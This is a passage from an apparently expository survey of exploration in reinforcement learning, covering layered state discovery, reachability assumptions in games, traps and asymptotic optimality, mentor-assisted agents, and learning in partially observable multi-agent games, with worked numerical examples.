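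Jin and colleagues' algorithm needs a complete list of states. A robot in an unfamiliar city has no such list, and the number of states might be infinite. An alternative is to have the agent discover which states are near its starting point and learn only those. *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration*, by Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2023), builds on a version of this problem that Lim and Auer posed in 2012.

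The agent receives no rewards, but it has a RESET action that returns it to the start from any state, so it cannot get stuck. A state is "L-controllable" if some policy reaches it from the start in at most L steps on average.

Learning every L-controllable state can still be far too hard. Suppose a door leads at random into one of 1,000 corridors. Each corridor has its own correct button, which opens the way to the same hall, and a wrong button sends the agent back to the start. An agent that knows every correct button reaches the hall in two steps, so the hall is L-controllable for L = 10. But to learn the buttons, the agent has to explore all 1,000 corridors, none of which is L-controllable, because finding any particular one takes about 2,000 steps on average.

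Lim and Auer therefore restricted the goal to states that the agent can reach by way of other states it has already learned to reach. Chen and colleagues show how to build this set in layers:

1. Begin with a set that contains only the start.
2. Find every state that the agent can reach in at most L steps on average if it presses RESET whenever it leaves the current set. These states form the new set.
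3. Repeat until the set stops growing.

In a row of rooms where each step takes the agent one room further, L = 3 gives the start, then rooms 1, 2 and 3. The process ends there because room 4 takes four steps. In the building with the 1,000 corridors, the agent has to press RESET in every corridor, so it never reaches the hall and isn't expected to learn it.

The final set is the smallest one that this procedure leaves unchanged. It is always finite, and the procedure takes at most as many rounds as the set has states. The procedure may also leave the set of all states unchanged, but that set can be exponentially larger.

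Their algorithm, Layered Autonomous Exploration, follows the same steps with estimated transition probabilities. It keeps newly reachable states in a waiting list and adds them to the known set only when it is confident that the layer is complete. With high probability, it ends with a policy for reaching each state in the final set in at most 1 + ε times as many steps as the best policy that stays within the set. Earlier algorithms allowed larger errors for nearby states. With L = 100 and ε = 0.1, the original standard allowed 110 steps to reach a state two steps away, whereas the new one allows 2.2.

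The number of steps this takes is at most of the order of

L · S′ · Γ · A / ε²

up to logarithmic factors. Here S′ is the number of states in the set for the slightly larger distance L(1 + ε), and Γ is the largest number of those states to which a single action can lead. The total number of states doesn't appear, so the environment can be infinite. The bound is smaller by a factor of L² than that of an earlier algorithm called DisCo. Under an extra assumption about how clearly the layers separate, it matches the known lower bound, again up to logarithms.

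Those logarithms matter. With L = 10, 50 states, Γ = 3, four actions and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 600,000 steps, but the full bound also contains the twelfth power of the logarithm of S′, which is about 13 million for 50 states. The theorem is more useful for understanding how the difficulty grows than for estimating how long a particular robot would need.

The vault fits this framework if B's habit counts as part of the environment. If B pushes with probability q, A needs 1/q pushes on average to get in. With L = 100, A has to learn about the vault if q is at least 0.01 but can leave it out if q is 0.005. The limit avoids an endless search, but A may miss a very good vault just beyond it. The framework also assumes that B won't change its habit, which is a separate problem for states that only a partner can open.

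### A reachability assumption in a game

He and Parker need a stronger condition for their two-player games. Their central learner knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. For each state-action pair that matters to the players' objectives, they take the joint policy most likely to reach it, then assume the least favourable transition probabilities that allow the same transitions. They define the reachability constant, p, as the lowest resulting probability of reaching any such pair, and assume that p is greater than zero.

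Taken literally, this is very demanding. If the only way to a pair depends on chance, the least favourable probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, so p would be zero. The implementation by He and Parker avoids a zero p by giving every possible transition a probability of at least one in 100,000. Two such transitions in a row could still reduce p to one in ten billion, even if each actually succeeds half the time.

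The exploration procedure works in rounds. The learner marks a pair as known after visiting it often enough. It then builds an artificial decision problem that gives a reward of 1 for reaching any unknown pair and ends there. It solves this problem by finding the joint policy with the highest worst-case probability of reaching an unknown pair, across all the transition probabilities that its data haven't ruled out.

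That chance is at least p as long as any pair is unknown. Some joint policy reaches any given unknown pair with probability p or more, and if it meets a different unknown pair on the way, it has succeeded anyway. The learner therefore plays a batch of about

ln(1/δₜ) / p

episodes in round t, where δₜ is the permitted probability that the whole batch misses. For p = 0.05 and δₜ = 0.01, that is 93 episodes. As with R-MAX, the learner eventually runs out of unknown pairs. The total number of episodes is at most of the order of

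R²H⁴S²A / (p · ε²)

up to logarithmic factors, where R is the largest possible reward and A is the number of joint actions.

In one test game, the players have to coordinate in three consecutive states to reach a goal. Targeted exploration took 43 million episodes in this game, compared with 730 million when both players acted at random. Planning for the worst case mattered much less than targeted exploration. An optimistic version of the same procedure needed almost the same number of episodes in all four games used to compare the two versions, although its value estimate was less accurate in the coordination game.

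The coordination game provides little evidence about small values of p, because the learner used about 30 episodes per round there, which is what the formula gives for p = 1. One run stopped with only 19 of the 20 pairs marked as known, but it still needed an accurate enough estimate for the last pair, because the stopping rule depends on the least certain estimate. For most of the run, a single poorly sampled pair had kept the learner from stopping. The policy it would have chosen if it had stopped earlier earned nothing for roughly the first third of the run, then half of the best possible value, and reached the full value only near the end.

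He and Parker defend the assumption by describing it as standard and comparing it to the communicating condition. They also say that without it no algorithm that learns by playing is certain to finish with a PAC guarantee in general, and that relaxing it usually requires a simulator or some other structured way of exploring. They point out that one can calculate which pairs are reachable from the list of possible transitions and remove the others beforehand.

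Removing unreachable pairs works for sealed rooms, but it doesn't help with pairs that are reachable only once in a million episodes. Jin and colleagues' algorithm achieves a PAC guarantee without any reachability constant, so the second argument isn't true of every learning problem. This is partly because the goals differ. Jin and colleagues measure a policy's value from the start of the episode, so a rare state contributes very little. He and Parker require that neither player could gain much by deviating from any state, including those that play almost never reaches, so a mistake in a rare state counts in full.

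### What the proofs need

Most of these proofs therefore need less than literal full coverage. Q-learning needs full coverage to find the correct value of every action in every state. An agent that only has to do well from its starting point needs enough visits to the state-action pairs that some policy reaches with non-negligible probability, given the accuracy required. If it only has to do as well as a particular policy, accurate knowledge of the pairs that policy visits can be enough, provided the agent is pessimistic about the value of unfamiliar pairs.

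In a game, even for an equilibrium judged only from the start, the data must also cover the pairs that a single agent could reach by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. In the original vault, for example, rounds in which A waits and B pushes don't show whether A would gain by pushing.

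## When exploring can do permanent harm

A trap is a state or set of states from which an agent can never regain the possibilities it had before, such as a room it can't leave. An agent that explores fully tries everything, including the actions that lead into traps.

Traps rule out a standard goal of learning theory, sublinear regret. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the environment from the start, and it is sublinear if the average loss per step goes to zero. Suppose an agent must first press a red or a green button. In one environment, pressing red gives a reward of 0 at every step from then on, and pressing green gives a reward of 1. In a second environment, the rewards are swapped. Before its first action, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in. If it presses red with probability x, its expected regret over T steps is x × T in the first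 environment and (1 − x) × T in the second. At least one of these is T/2 or more, however large T becomes, so the agent can't have sublinear regret in both environments.

Most of the guarantees discussed so far avoid this problem because each episode starts over. An agent that pressed the wrong button would lose one episode and know to avoid that button in the next.

Suppose each push at the vault door carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident after which A receives no more reward. If B always pushes, A needs 185 pushes to estimate its average reward inside, and it survives them with probability 0.999¹⁸⁵, or about 0.83. If B pushes in one round out of a hundred, A needs about 18,500 pushes, and its chance of surviving them is about one in a hundred million.

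The accident also changes what A should do. In the good world with B always pushing, a push earns 0.4 more than waiting but reduces A's expected future earnings by a thousandth. A should therefore wait if it can expect to earn more than 400 in future, and it can earn 400 by waiting for 1,000 rounds. A can't safely measure the risk. To be 95% sure that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, A needs about 3,000 pushes without an accident. If the risk is exactly 1 in 1,000, A has only a 5% chance of surviving that many.

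### Optimal from here on

An agent that can't avoid every trap might still do as well as possible from wherever it ends up. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of this goal. Let hₜ be the agent's history at step t. The value of a policy is its expected future reward from that point, discounted and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write V*(hₜ) for the highest value any policy could achieve from hₜ in the true environment, and V(hₜ) for the value of the agent's own policy. The agent is

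- **strongly asymptotically optimal** if V*(hₜ) − V(hₜ) goes to zero in every environment in a given class
- **weakly asymptotically optimal** if the average of this difference over all steps so far goes to zero in every such environment

A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a shrinking fraction of its time.

Both values start from hₜ, which includes whatever the agent has already done to itself. Once it has pressed the fatal button, every policy has a value of 0, so the difference is zero and the trapped agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter think this seems unavoidable when learning in environments with traps, and note that it also affects PAC guarantees for ordinary Markov decision processes.

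Even this lenient standard is hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter consider all deterministic environments that a computer program could simulate, and obtain these results for policies that don't use chance.

| Goal | How the agent discounts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimality | Any computable schedule | Impossible |
| Weak optimality | Geometric (step k has weight γᵏ) | Impossible for a computable policy |
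| Weak optimality | Step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)) | Impossible |

The proof of the first result uses an environment in which the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long unbroken runs of "down". A second environment is identical until then, but afterwards it gives a reward of 1 for every further "down" that follows a long enough unbroken run of them. The agent never makes such a run, so it never discovers the higher reward, and its value stays at least 1/4 below the best possible.

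The second result is easier to prove. For any computable policy with two actions, one can write an environment that computes which action the policy will choose and rewards only the other one.

In the third case, the agent becomes more far-sighted as it ages. At step 1,000, half of the total weight falls on steps 1,000 to 1,999. At step 1,000,000, half falls on the next million steps. To find out whether an unfamiliar course of action works well in the long run, the agent has to explore for about as many steps as it has already taken, so exploration can't shrink to a negligible fraction of its time.

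For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent that is stochastic and not computable. It keeps a list of all the environments in the class and normally follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history. At step t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of random actions lasting log t steps. The bursts never stop, and they eventually become longer than the period over which rewards matter much, but they take up a shrinking share of the agent's time. With natural logarithms, the agent starts about 14 bursts in its first million steps, none longer than about 14 steps.

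Randomness also makes strong optimality possible. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, emphasises that the impossibility proof covers only deterministic policies. An agent that randomises can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring goes to zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this to build an agent called Inq, short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner".

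Inq starts with a prior over all computable environments, including those that involve chance, and gives simpler ones more weight. It considers "expeditions" of every length m, each planned to teach it as much as possible about which environment it is in. The more Inq expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the expedition's next step, up to a probability of 1/(m²(m + 1)). For a three-step expedition the limit is 1/36 per step, so Inq has at most a 1 in 46,656 chance of completing a particular one.

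The prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, so Inq has a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring goes to zero. Eventually it can accurately predict the results of any course of action over any fixed number of steps, so it can choose the best one. The proof requires that Inq doesn't become more far-sighted over time, and Inq isn't computable. Cohen and colleagues add that strong asymptotic optimality is "not a guarantee of efficacy". An agent that destroys itself in the first step and then receives zero reward forever also satisfies the definition.

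### Counting mistakes without going back

Asymptotic optimality doesn't limit how long learning takes, and Leike notes that a polynomial limit is impossible in general environments. A limit becomes possible if the agent starts with a finite list of candidate environments. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for any list of N environments that includes the true one. The environments can have traps and hidden states, and what happens next can depend on the agent's entire history.

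Their algorithm, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning or MERL, repeats the following steps:

1. Take the best policy for each environment still on the list. Among these policies, find the one about whose reward over the next d steps two remaining environments disagree most.
2. If they disagree by more than ε/4, follow that policy for d steps and compare the reward received with both predictions.
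3. If no disagreement is that large, take one step of the best policy for the first environment on the list.
4. Remove an environment once its accumulated prediction errors are too large to be bad luck.

Rewards still matter for d steps, where d = (1 / (1 − γ)) · ln(8 / ((1 − γ)ε)). This is about 67 steps when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. As long as the true environment is on the list, at least one of the two predictions in step 2 is wrong by more than ε/8, so each exploration phase provides evidence against a false environment. Once there are no large disagreements, it hardly matters which remaining environment is the true one.

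With probability at least 1 − δ, MERL is within ε of the best value at all but at most about

N / ( ε² · (1 − γ)³ )

steps, up to constants and logarithmic factors. For two environments and the same γ and ε, this is 200,000. The constants and logarithms in the proof raise the figure to several hundred trillion, so the formula is mainly useful for showing how the difficulty grows.

The counting proofs relied on estimating transition probabilities from repeated visits to the same state. In a general environment no history occurs twice, so MERL tests predictions of total reward, which it can do wherever it is. It never has to return to an earlier state, because an error at step t means V*(hₜ) − V(hₜ) > ε, and both values are measured from the agent's current history.

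This makes the theorem very general, but it also means that falling into a trap adds little to an agent's error count. Given the two environments with the red and green buttons, MERL presses one of the buttons in its first exploration phase, and in one of the environments that button is fatal. In that environment it makes only one error, at the first step, although its regret grows by 1 at every step forever. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that in some classes of environments, an agent achieves the lowest sample complexity by entering a trap as soon as possible, since it can't make further errors there. They consider this a failure of the criterion rather than of MERL, which doesn't seek out traps to avoid further errors.

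If the class of environments is infinite, N becomes the number of groups needed to cover it. Every policy must have nearly the same value in all the environments in a group, after every history. If the class is compact in this sense, finitely many groups are enough and the theorem still holds. Without compactness, there is generally no finite bound. For example, the class of all environments includes, for every policy, an environment that makes that policy fail infinitely often. The class of all computable environments has no finite bound either.

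The dependence on N is unavoidable in general. Suppose there are N actions, and in each of N environments a different action is slightly better than the rest. The agent then has to test every action. For more structured problems, the bound can be far too pessimistic. For Markov decision processes, it grows exponentially with the number of states, whereas specialised algorithms achieve at most quadratic growth.

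### Why thorough explorers come to harm

The definitions of asymptotic optimality allow an agent to fall into a trap. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that an agent that meets them will almost certainly do so if it keeps getting the opportunity. For strong optimality, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.
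2. The true environment has no "heaven", which means that the agent's value never approaches the maximum.
3. The agent therefore tries every computable course of action, for any number of steps, infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.
4. Some such situation offers a course of action that would destroy the agent with a probability of at least some fixed p > 0.
5. The agent therefore destroys itself with probability 1.

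The third step is the main part of the argument. Suppose a situation keeps recurring, but the agent tries some course of action in it only ten times. Another computable environment is identical until the eleventh try, after which all rewards are as high as possible forever. The agent's history is equally compatible with that environment. There, because the agent never tries again, it falls well below the best value every time the situation recurs. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal in that environment, which contradicts the first premise. The second premise rules out the case where the agent is already getting nearly the highest possible reward and so has no reason to keep looking.

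Finally, the chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. If the fourth premise is false, opportunities for destruction eventually stop recurring, and Cohen and colleagues call the agent "incapacitated". For weak optimality, they prove a similar result about situations that take up a fixed share of the agent's time.

"Incapacitated" is a loaded word for an agent that lacks the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues concede that it wouldn't suit a chess program, but they argue that a person or an autopilot could lose this ability only by losing many others. The argument about destruction also applies to any other event, good or bad, so the agent eventually brings about everything it keeps getting a fair chance to bring about.

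The theorem doesn't limit how long destruction takes, so an agent can satisfy it and still survive for longer than anyone has a practical use for the agent. Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent explores for only about 100 of its first million steps. If half of those were pushes at the dangerous vault, its chance of surviving them would be about 95%.

The first premise is also very demanding because it requires the agent to take seriously the possibility that an action that has failed ten times, or ten million, will lead to heaven on the next attempt. An agent that considers fewer candidate environments can rule this out. With high probability, MERL, for example, explores only a bounded number of times. But a shorter list helps only if it contains the true environment, and MERL can still fall into a trap before it stops exploring.

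### Deciding not to look

The argument doesn't apply to a Bayesian agent that simply maximises its expected reward, because such an agent isn't asymptotically optimal. It explores only when it expects the information to be worth the reward it may lose, so it may stop exploring for good. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can always take a reward of 1/2. A second action gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward of 1, and its discount factor is 0.9.

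At the first step, the second action has a 1/4 chance of paying already. If the agent tries it once and goes back to the safe reward if it fails, its expected value is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. This is better than 0.5, so exploring is worthwhile. Now suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. It is then 102/103 sure that the action will never pay. Another attempt is worth at most

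(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

so the agent never tries again. If the action starts to pay at step 150, the agent earns half of what it could for the rest of its life.

Leike presents a general theorem by Orseau to the same effect. For any Bayesian agent that considers all computable environments, there is a computable environment in which the agent eventually falls 1/2 short of the best value at every step. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

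How much this harms the agent in practice depends on its prior. Never pushing at the vault may be the best thing A can do if it correctly suspects that pushing is dangerous, but if it is wrong, it will never find out. Leike notes that a Bayesian agent with an unsuitable prior can fail in this way even if every mistake is reversible, provided it doesn't become more far-sighted over time. AIXI, the idealised Bayesian agent, therefore has no general protection against either kind of error, since caution doesn't help if its prior favours pressing the fatal button.

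### Making mistakes recoverable

The most common remedy is to assume that traps don't exist. Cohen and colleagues call this the ergodicity assumption, although they define it as the weaker communicating condition. Leike uses a recoverability assumption, which also applies to environments without a fixed set of states. Roughly, it requires that an agent that has behaved badly and then switches to the best policy can eventually expect almost as much future reward as if it had behaved well throughout.

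Recoverability links asymptotic optimality to regret. If past mistakes hardly affect what an agent can still achieve, doing well from its current position amounts to doing well compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. Leike proves that Thompson sampling (also called posterior sampling) achieves sublinear regret in recoverable environments. The buttons and the dangerous vault both violate the recoverability assumption.

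For an agent that heavily discounts future rewards, a long detour is nearly as bad as a trap, even if the agent can get back. If a wrong turn leads to 100 steps without reward and the discount factor is 0.9, everything the agent earns after returning has only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, of its usual weight.

Engineers can sometimes make the assumption true, for example by training in a simulator or putting barriers around dangerous places. Cohen and colleagues compare this to how parents let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. But an algorithm designed for recoverable environments has no built-in caution, so it can fail completely in an environment where mistakes can be permanent.

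### Learning from a mentor

Even if nobody can remove the traps, a mentor may know how to avoid them. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. When it expects to learn enough about its environment or its mentor's policy, it is likely to let the mentor choose the next action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

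They prove that the probability of Mentee handing over control goes to zero and that, in the limit, Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's. The proof assumes that Mentee considers the mentor's true policy possible from the start and doesn't become more far-sighted over time. This result is weaker than sublinear regret because it compares Mentee with the mentor rather than with the best possible policy, but it doesn't require recoverability.

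Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee isn't guaranteed to be safe. It can misjudge an unfamiliar action and enter a trap while trying to earn reward. The theorem would still hold in that case, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current position, and a mentor can't do any better from inside a trap.

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a grid of 100 cells. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than Inq, Thompson sampling and another weakly optimal agent. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to its mentor in about 7% of steps. The test doesn't show how Mentee would do with a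 mentor who misses some of the traps. At the vault, for instance, a mentor who doesn't know about the accidents might push on A's behalf, with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model an agent whose payoff for each action is the probability that the action avoids catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. It can ask a mentor what to do, but only a limited number of times. They show that, in general, an algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn under standard conditions, where there is no danger, their algorithm's regret and the fraction of rounds in which it asks for help both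 go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

The regret in this result is much smaller than learning theorists usually require. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that the goal has to be "subconstant" regret, meaning that the total over all T rounds, not just the average per round, goes to zero as T increases. Theorists normally consider a total proportional to √T good. Over a million rounds, that total could be 1,000, which would be an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in every round. This is the same as the risk of pushing at the vault, and an agent that faced it every round would have practically no chance of surviving.

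## When the agent cannot tell which state it has visited

Even an agent that can reach every state safely may not know which state it has reached. In a partially observed stochastic game, "coverage" can mean that the agent has encountered every hidden state, every observation or every history. Only coverage of every history is enough by itself, and it is infeasible in all but the shortest games.

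### Hidden states, observations and histories

An agent can visit the hidden states many times and learn nothing from the visits. When A couldn't tell whether the vault door had opened, it also couldn't distinguish the bad world with a B that always pushes from the good world with a B that pushes in one round out of eight. If A pushes 2,000 times, it enters the vault 2,000 times in the first case and about 250 times in the second. Both are more than the 185 visits that would normally be enough to estimate the average reward inside.

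An agent can easily check its coverage of observations, because it sees them. In this example, A receives a reward of 0 or 1, and 2,000 pushes produce hundreds of each. A can't use these counts to check its coverage of hidden states, because they don't show which state produced which reward.

Covering every history would be enough in principle. An agent with perfect recall always knows its own history, and it has nothing else to base a decision on, so the counting proof works if each history counts as a state. The trouble is that histories multiply. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, give a lower limit on the number of joint histories at step h:

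(number of joint observations × number of joint actions)ʰ⁻¹

A single agent with two observations and two actions has 4²⁹ possible histories at step 30, or about 288 quadrillion. At a million episodes a second, it would need more than 9,000 years to see each history once.

The model that produces all these histories can be very small. Liu and colleagues describe an environment with two states, two actions and two observations, specified by three probabilities per step. They prove that writing out H steps of it as a tree of histories, the usual form for card games, takes at least 4ᴴ⁻¹ separate observations. For 30 steps, fewer than 100 numbers therefore generate the 288 quadrillion histories. An agent could estimate those numbers instead of covering every history, but only if its observations carry enough information about the hidden state.

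### The combination lock

The standard example of observations that carry no information is a combination lock. In each episode the agent takes H actions, and only one sequence is correct. The hidden state is either "on track" or "off track". The agent starts on track and stays there as long as it takes the correct action at each step. After one wrong action it is off track for the rest of the episode. It receives the same blank observation in both states until the end, when it gets a reward of 1 if it is still on track and 0 if it isn't.

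With two actions and 30 steps, there are 2³⁰ sequences, about 1.07 billion. A failed attempt rules out only the sequence the agent just tried, because the agent doesn't learn which action was wrong. If every sequence is equally likely to be correct, no method is better than trying a new one each time, and the agent needs about 537 million episodes to have an even chance of success.

Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, proved a lower bound for locks with a random final reward. Finding a sequence within ε of the best is then as hard as finding the best of Kᴴ slot machines, where K is the number of actions, and it takes on the order of

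Kᴴ / ε²

episodes. With ε = 0.1, that is 107 billion for the 30-step lock, apart from constants. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) (a POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process) adds a lower bound on regret, which doesn't follow directly from the earlier results.

The same lock is easy if the agent can see its state. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that an optimistic agent then tries a new action whenever it returns to a familiar state, and needs only polynomially many episodes in H. The agent can see where each failed attempt went wrong, so with two actions to choose from, it opens the 30-step lock within 31 attempts.

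The 2025 paper also constructs a lock in which each observation belongs to only one hidden state, but each state has many possible observations. With 30 steps, an on-track state has about 1.07 billion and an off-track state about 1.15 quintillion. The agent will rarely see the same observation twice, so it has little chance to learn which observations come from the same state. Data that cover the hidden states well exist for this lock, but the learner still needs exponentially many samples.

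These are worst-case results. For every algorithm there is some lock that defeats it, but in an ordinary problem the agent may get hints along the way, receive partial credit for a nearly correct sequence, or be shown afterwards what happened. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) studies agents that learn the hidden states in hindsight. For the lock, this would again reduce the number of attempts to at most 31. In general, such agents still need at least about XY/ε² episodes in the worst case, where X is the number of hidden states and Y the number of observations. With ten of each and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 episodes.

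### Observations that reveal enough

Suppose the lock has a light that comes on after every action. Green means the agent is on track and red means it is off track, but the light is right only 55% of the time.

| Light | Probability if on track | Probability if off track |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Red | 0.45 | 0.55 |

These four numbers form the observation matrix. It converts probabilities for the hidden states into probabilities for the observations. To see how much information survives, take the difference between being certainly on track, (1, 0), and being certainly off track, (0, 1). That difference is (1, −1), and the matrix turns it into

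(0.55 − 0.45, 0.45 − 0.55) = (0.1, −0.1)

which is a tenth as long. The smallest factor by which a matrix with at least as many rows as columns can change the length of a vector is its smallest singular value, here 0.1. If the light were always right, the value would be 1. If it were right half the time, the value would be 0 and the light would be useless.

The later theorem for games builds on a single-agent paper, *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022). It calls an environment α-weakly revealing if the smallest singular value of its observation matrix is at least α at every step. If α is above zero, no two different mixtures of hidden states produce the same observation probabilities. The condition is "weak" because a single observation may reveal very little about the hidden state, as with the light. The paper proves that under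 this condition an agent can find a near-optimal policy in a number of episodes polynomial in 1/α, the episode length and the numbers of states, actions and observations.

The light lets the agent learn the lock one action at a time. The agent takes the same first action in many episodes and records how often the light turns green afterwards. The true frequency is 55% if the action is correct and 45% if it isn't. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,419 episodes per decision are enough to tell which, with at most a 5% chance of any error across all 30 decisions. The agent then fixes the first action and tests the second in the same way. It opens the lock after at most 30 × 1,419 = 42,570 episodes, instead of hundreds of millions, although it never knows for certain which state it is in.

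A smaller α makes learning slower, and no algorithm can avoid this. Liu, Chung and colleagues prove this with a lock that gives a correct signal with probability α at each step and a meaningless one otherwise. If α is one in a million and an episode has 30 steps, an agent that plays 16,666 episodes has about a 62% chance of seeing only meaningless signals. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) makes the problem harder by requiring the agent to find its way through a visible tree of choices to reach a lock whose two hidden states are as difficult to tell apart as the revealing condition allows.

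If there are more hidden states than observations, a single observation can't satisfy the condition. The agent can instead use m observations in a row and the actions between them. With two possible actions and two possible observations, six observations and the five actions between them can form 2,048 sequences, enough in principle to distinguish 1,000 states. But the agent has to try different action sequences, so the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with m.

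### Several agents with pooled records

One could extend the condition to a game by requiring each agent's own observations to be revealing, or by requiring this only of all agents' observations taken together. Liu and colleagues prove that the joint condition, which is much weaker, is enough.

Suppose agents A and B each see a light that is red or green with equal probability. The lights have the same colour when the agents are on track and different colours when they are off track. One light alone gives no information about the state, so each agent's own observation matrix has a smallest singular value of 0. Seeing both lights reveals the state, and the joint observation matrix has a smallest singular value of about 0.71.

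The joint condition is enough because a central algorithm controls all the agents while they learn and has access to all their records. To estimate the environment, it can treat them as one agent that takes the joint action and receives the joint observation. Each agent's resulting policy still uses only that agent's own history.

The algorithm combines optimism with maximum likelihood, which means preferring the models that give the recorded data the highest probability. For example, if a light turns green 58 times out of 100, a model in which it is green 55% of the time gives that record about 25 times the probability that a 45% model does. In each episode the algorithm

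1. lists every α-revealing model whose likelihood is close to the highest
2. calculates, for each agent and each deterministic joint policy, the highest value that any listed model allows
3. treats these values as the payoffs of a game in which each agent chooses a whole policy, and finds an equilibrium of that game
4. plays the equilibrium, adds the results to the records and updates the list

With high probability, the true model always stays on the list. If the optimistic values are accurate, the equilibrium is nearly an equilibrium of the real game. If those values are too high, playing the policy tends to produce data that the over-optimistic models predicted badly, and the algorithm then removes those models from the list. The algorithm does not need to identify which hidden states it has visited, and the theorem needs no reachability constant.

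After k episodes, the total amount by which the agents' policies have fallen short of equilibrium is at most about

(S²AO / α²) · √( k · (S²A + SO) )

times a polynomial in H and logarithmic factors. S is the number of hidden states, A the number of joint actions and O the number of joint observations. To bring the average shortfall down to ε, the algorithm therefore needs about

S⁴A²O² · (S²A + SO) / (α⁴ε²)

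episodes. It then returns one of the joint policies it has played, chosen at random, which is an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability at least 1/2.

Two agents with two actions and two observations each have A = O = 4. With four hidden states, α = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 524 million episodes. Lowering α to 0.1 raises this to 5.2 trillion. Each additional agent of the same kind doubles both A and O, which multiplies the number of episodes by 32 even if the number of hidden states stays the same, so ten agents would need about a trillion times as many episodes as two.

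The computation is even less practical. For the two caregivers and a four-step episode, the game in step 3 would have about 206 trillion entries, one for each pair of deterministic policies. Liu and colleagues count only samples and accept that their algorithm is computationally inefficient.

Pooling the players' records is essential. Liu and colleagues construct a zero-sum game with α = 1 in which the learner controls one player and never sees what the opponent observes. At each step the learner chooses between two routes, and the opponent can see it on one of them. If the opponent has seen the learner, it blocks the learner at the end. Otherwise it makes a fixed guess that is wrong half the time. The learner must find the one series of routes that keeps it unseen, which is a combination lock again, even though the opponent follows a fixed policy that the learner knows. If the players can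 watch replays from each other's point of view after each episode, a variant of the algorithm keeps the learner's regret, measured against the best value it could guarantee itself against any opponent, to the order of √k. Opponents that adapt to the learner cause further problems.

### Sharing information during play

Pooled records help the algorithm learn the model, but they leave each agent guessing what the others know while it acts. Liu and Zhang let the agents exchange information during play as well. They consider five arrangements:

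- All agents share everything at once.
- All agents share everything one step late.
- One agent's observations reach the other at once, and the other's arrive one step late.
- Only one agent's actions affect the state. Its observations reach the other at once, and the other's arrive after a fixed delay.
- No agent's actions affect the state, and all observations arrive after a fixed delay.

Sharing gives the agents common information, such as everything that happened up to the previous step. In these arrangements, all agents can use this information to calculate the same probabilities for the hidden state and for what each of them knows privately, whatever policies they have followed so far. An algorithm can then treat the common information as a visible state. In each such state, it chooses a rule for each agent that assigns an action to every piece of private information the agent might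 have.

Sharing doesn't reduce the number of histories, because it only moves information from private to common. Liu and Zhang therefore also keep only the most recent common information. This works if the observations are informative enough for the agents to estimate the current state without the older information. Their condition, γ-observability, is similar to weak revealing but measures differences by adding up absolute values. With the lock's light, a difference of (1, −1) between state distributions becomes a difference of (0.1, −0.1) between colour distributions. The sum falls from 2 to 0.2, so γ is 0.1. Equivalently, the light shows the true state 10% of the time and a random colour otherwise.

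They prove that sharing and observability are both necessary for efficient computation. With only one of them, finding an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard, which means that computer scientists don't expect any algorithm to do it in polynomial time. For instance, if two agents share everything but observe nothing useful, they face the same planning problem as a single agent that observes nothing useful. If one agent sees the whole state but can't tell the agent that has to act, their joint observations reveal the state perfectly, but the acting agent still doesn't know it.

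With both conditions, their algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in zero-sum and cooperative games, and a correlated equilibrium in other games. It does so with probability at least 1 − δ, and its computing time and number of samples are both at most

(AO)^( C · γ⁻⁴ · ln(SHO / (γε)) ) · ln(1/δ)

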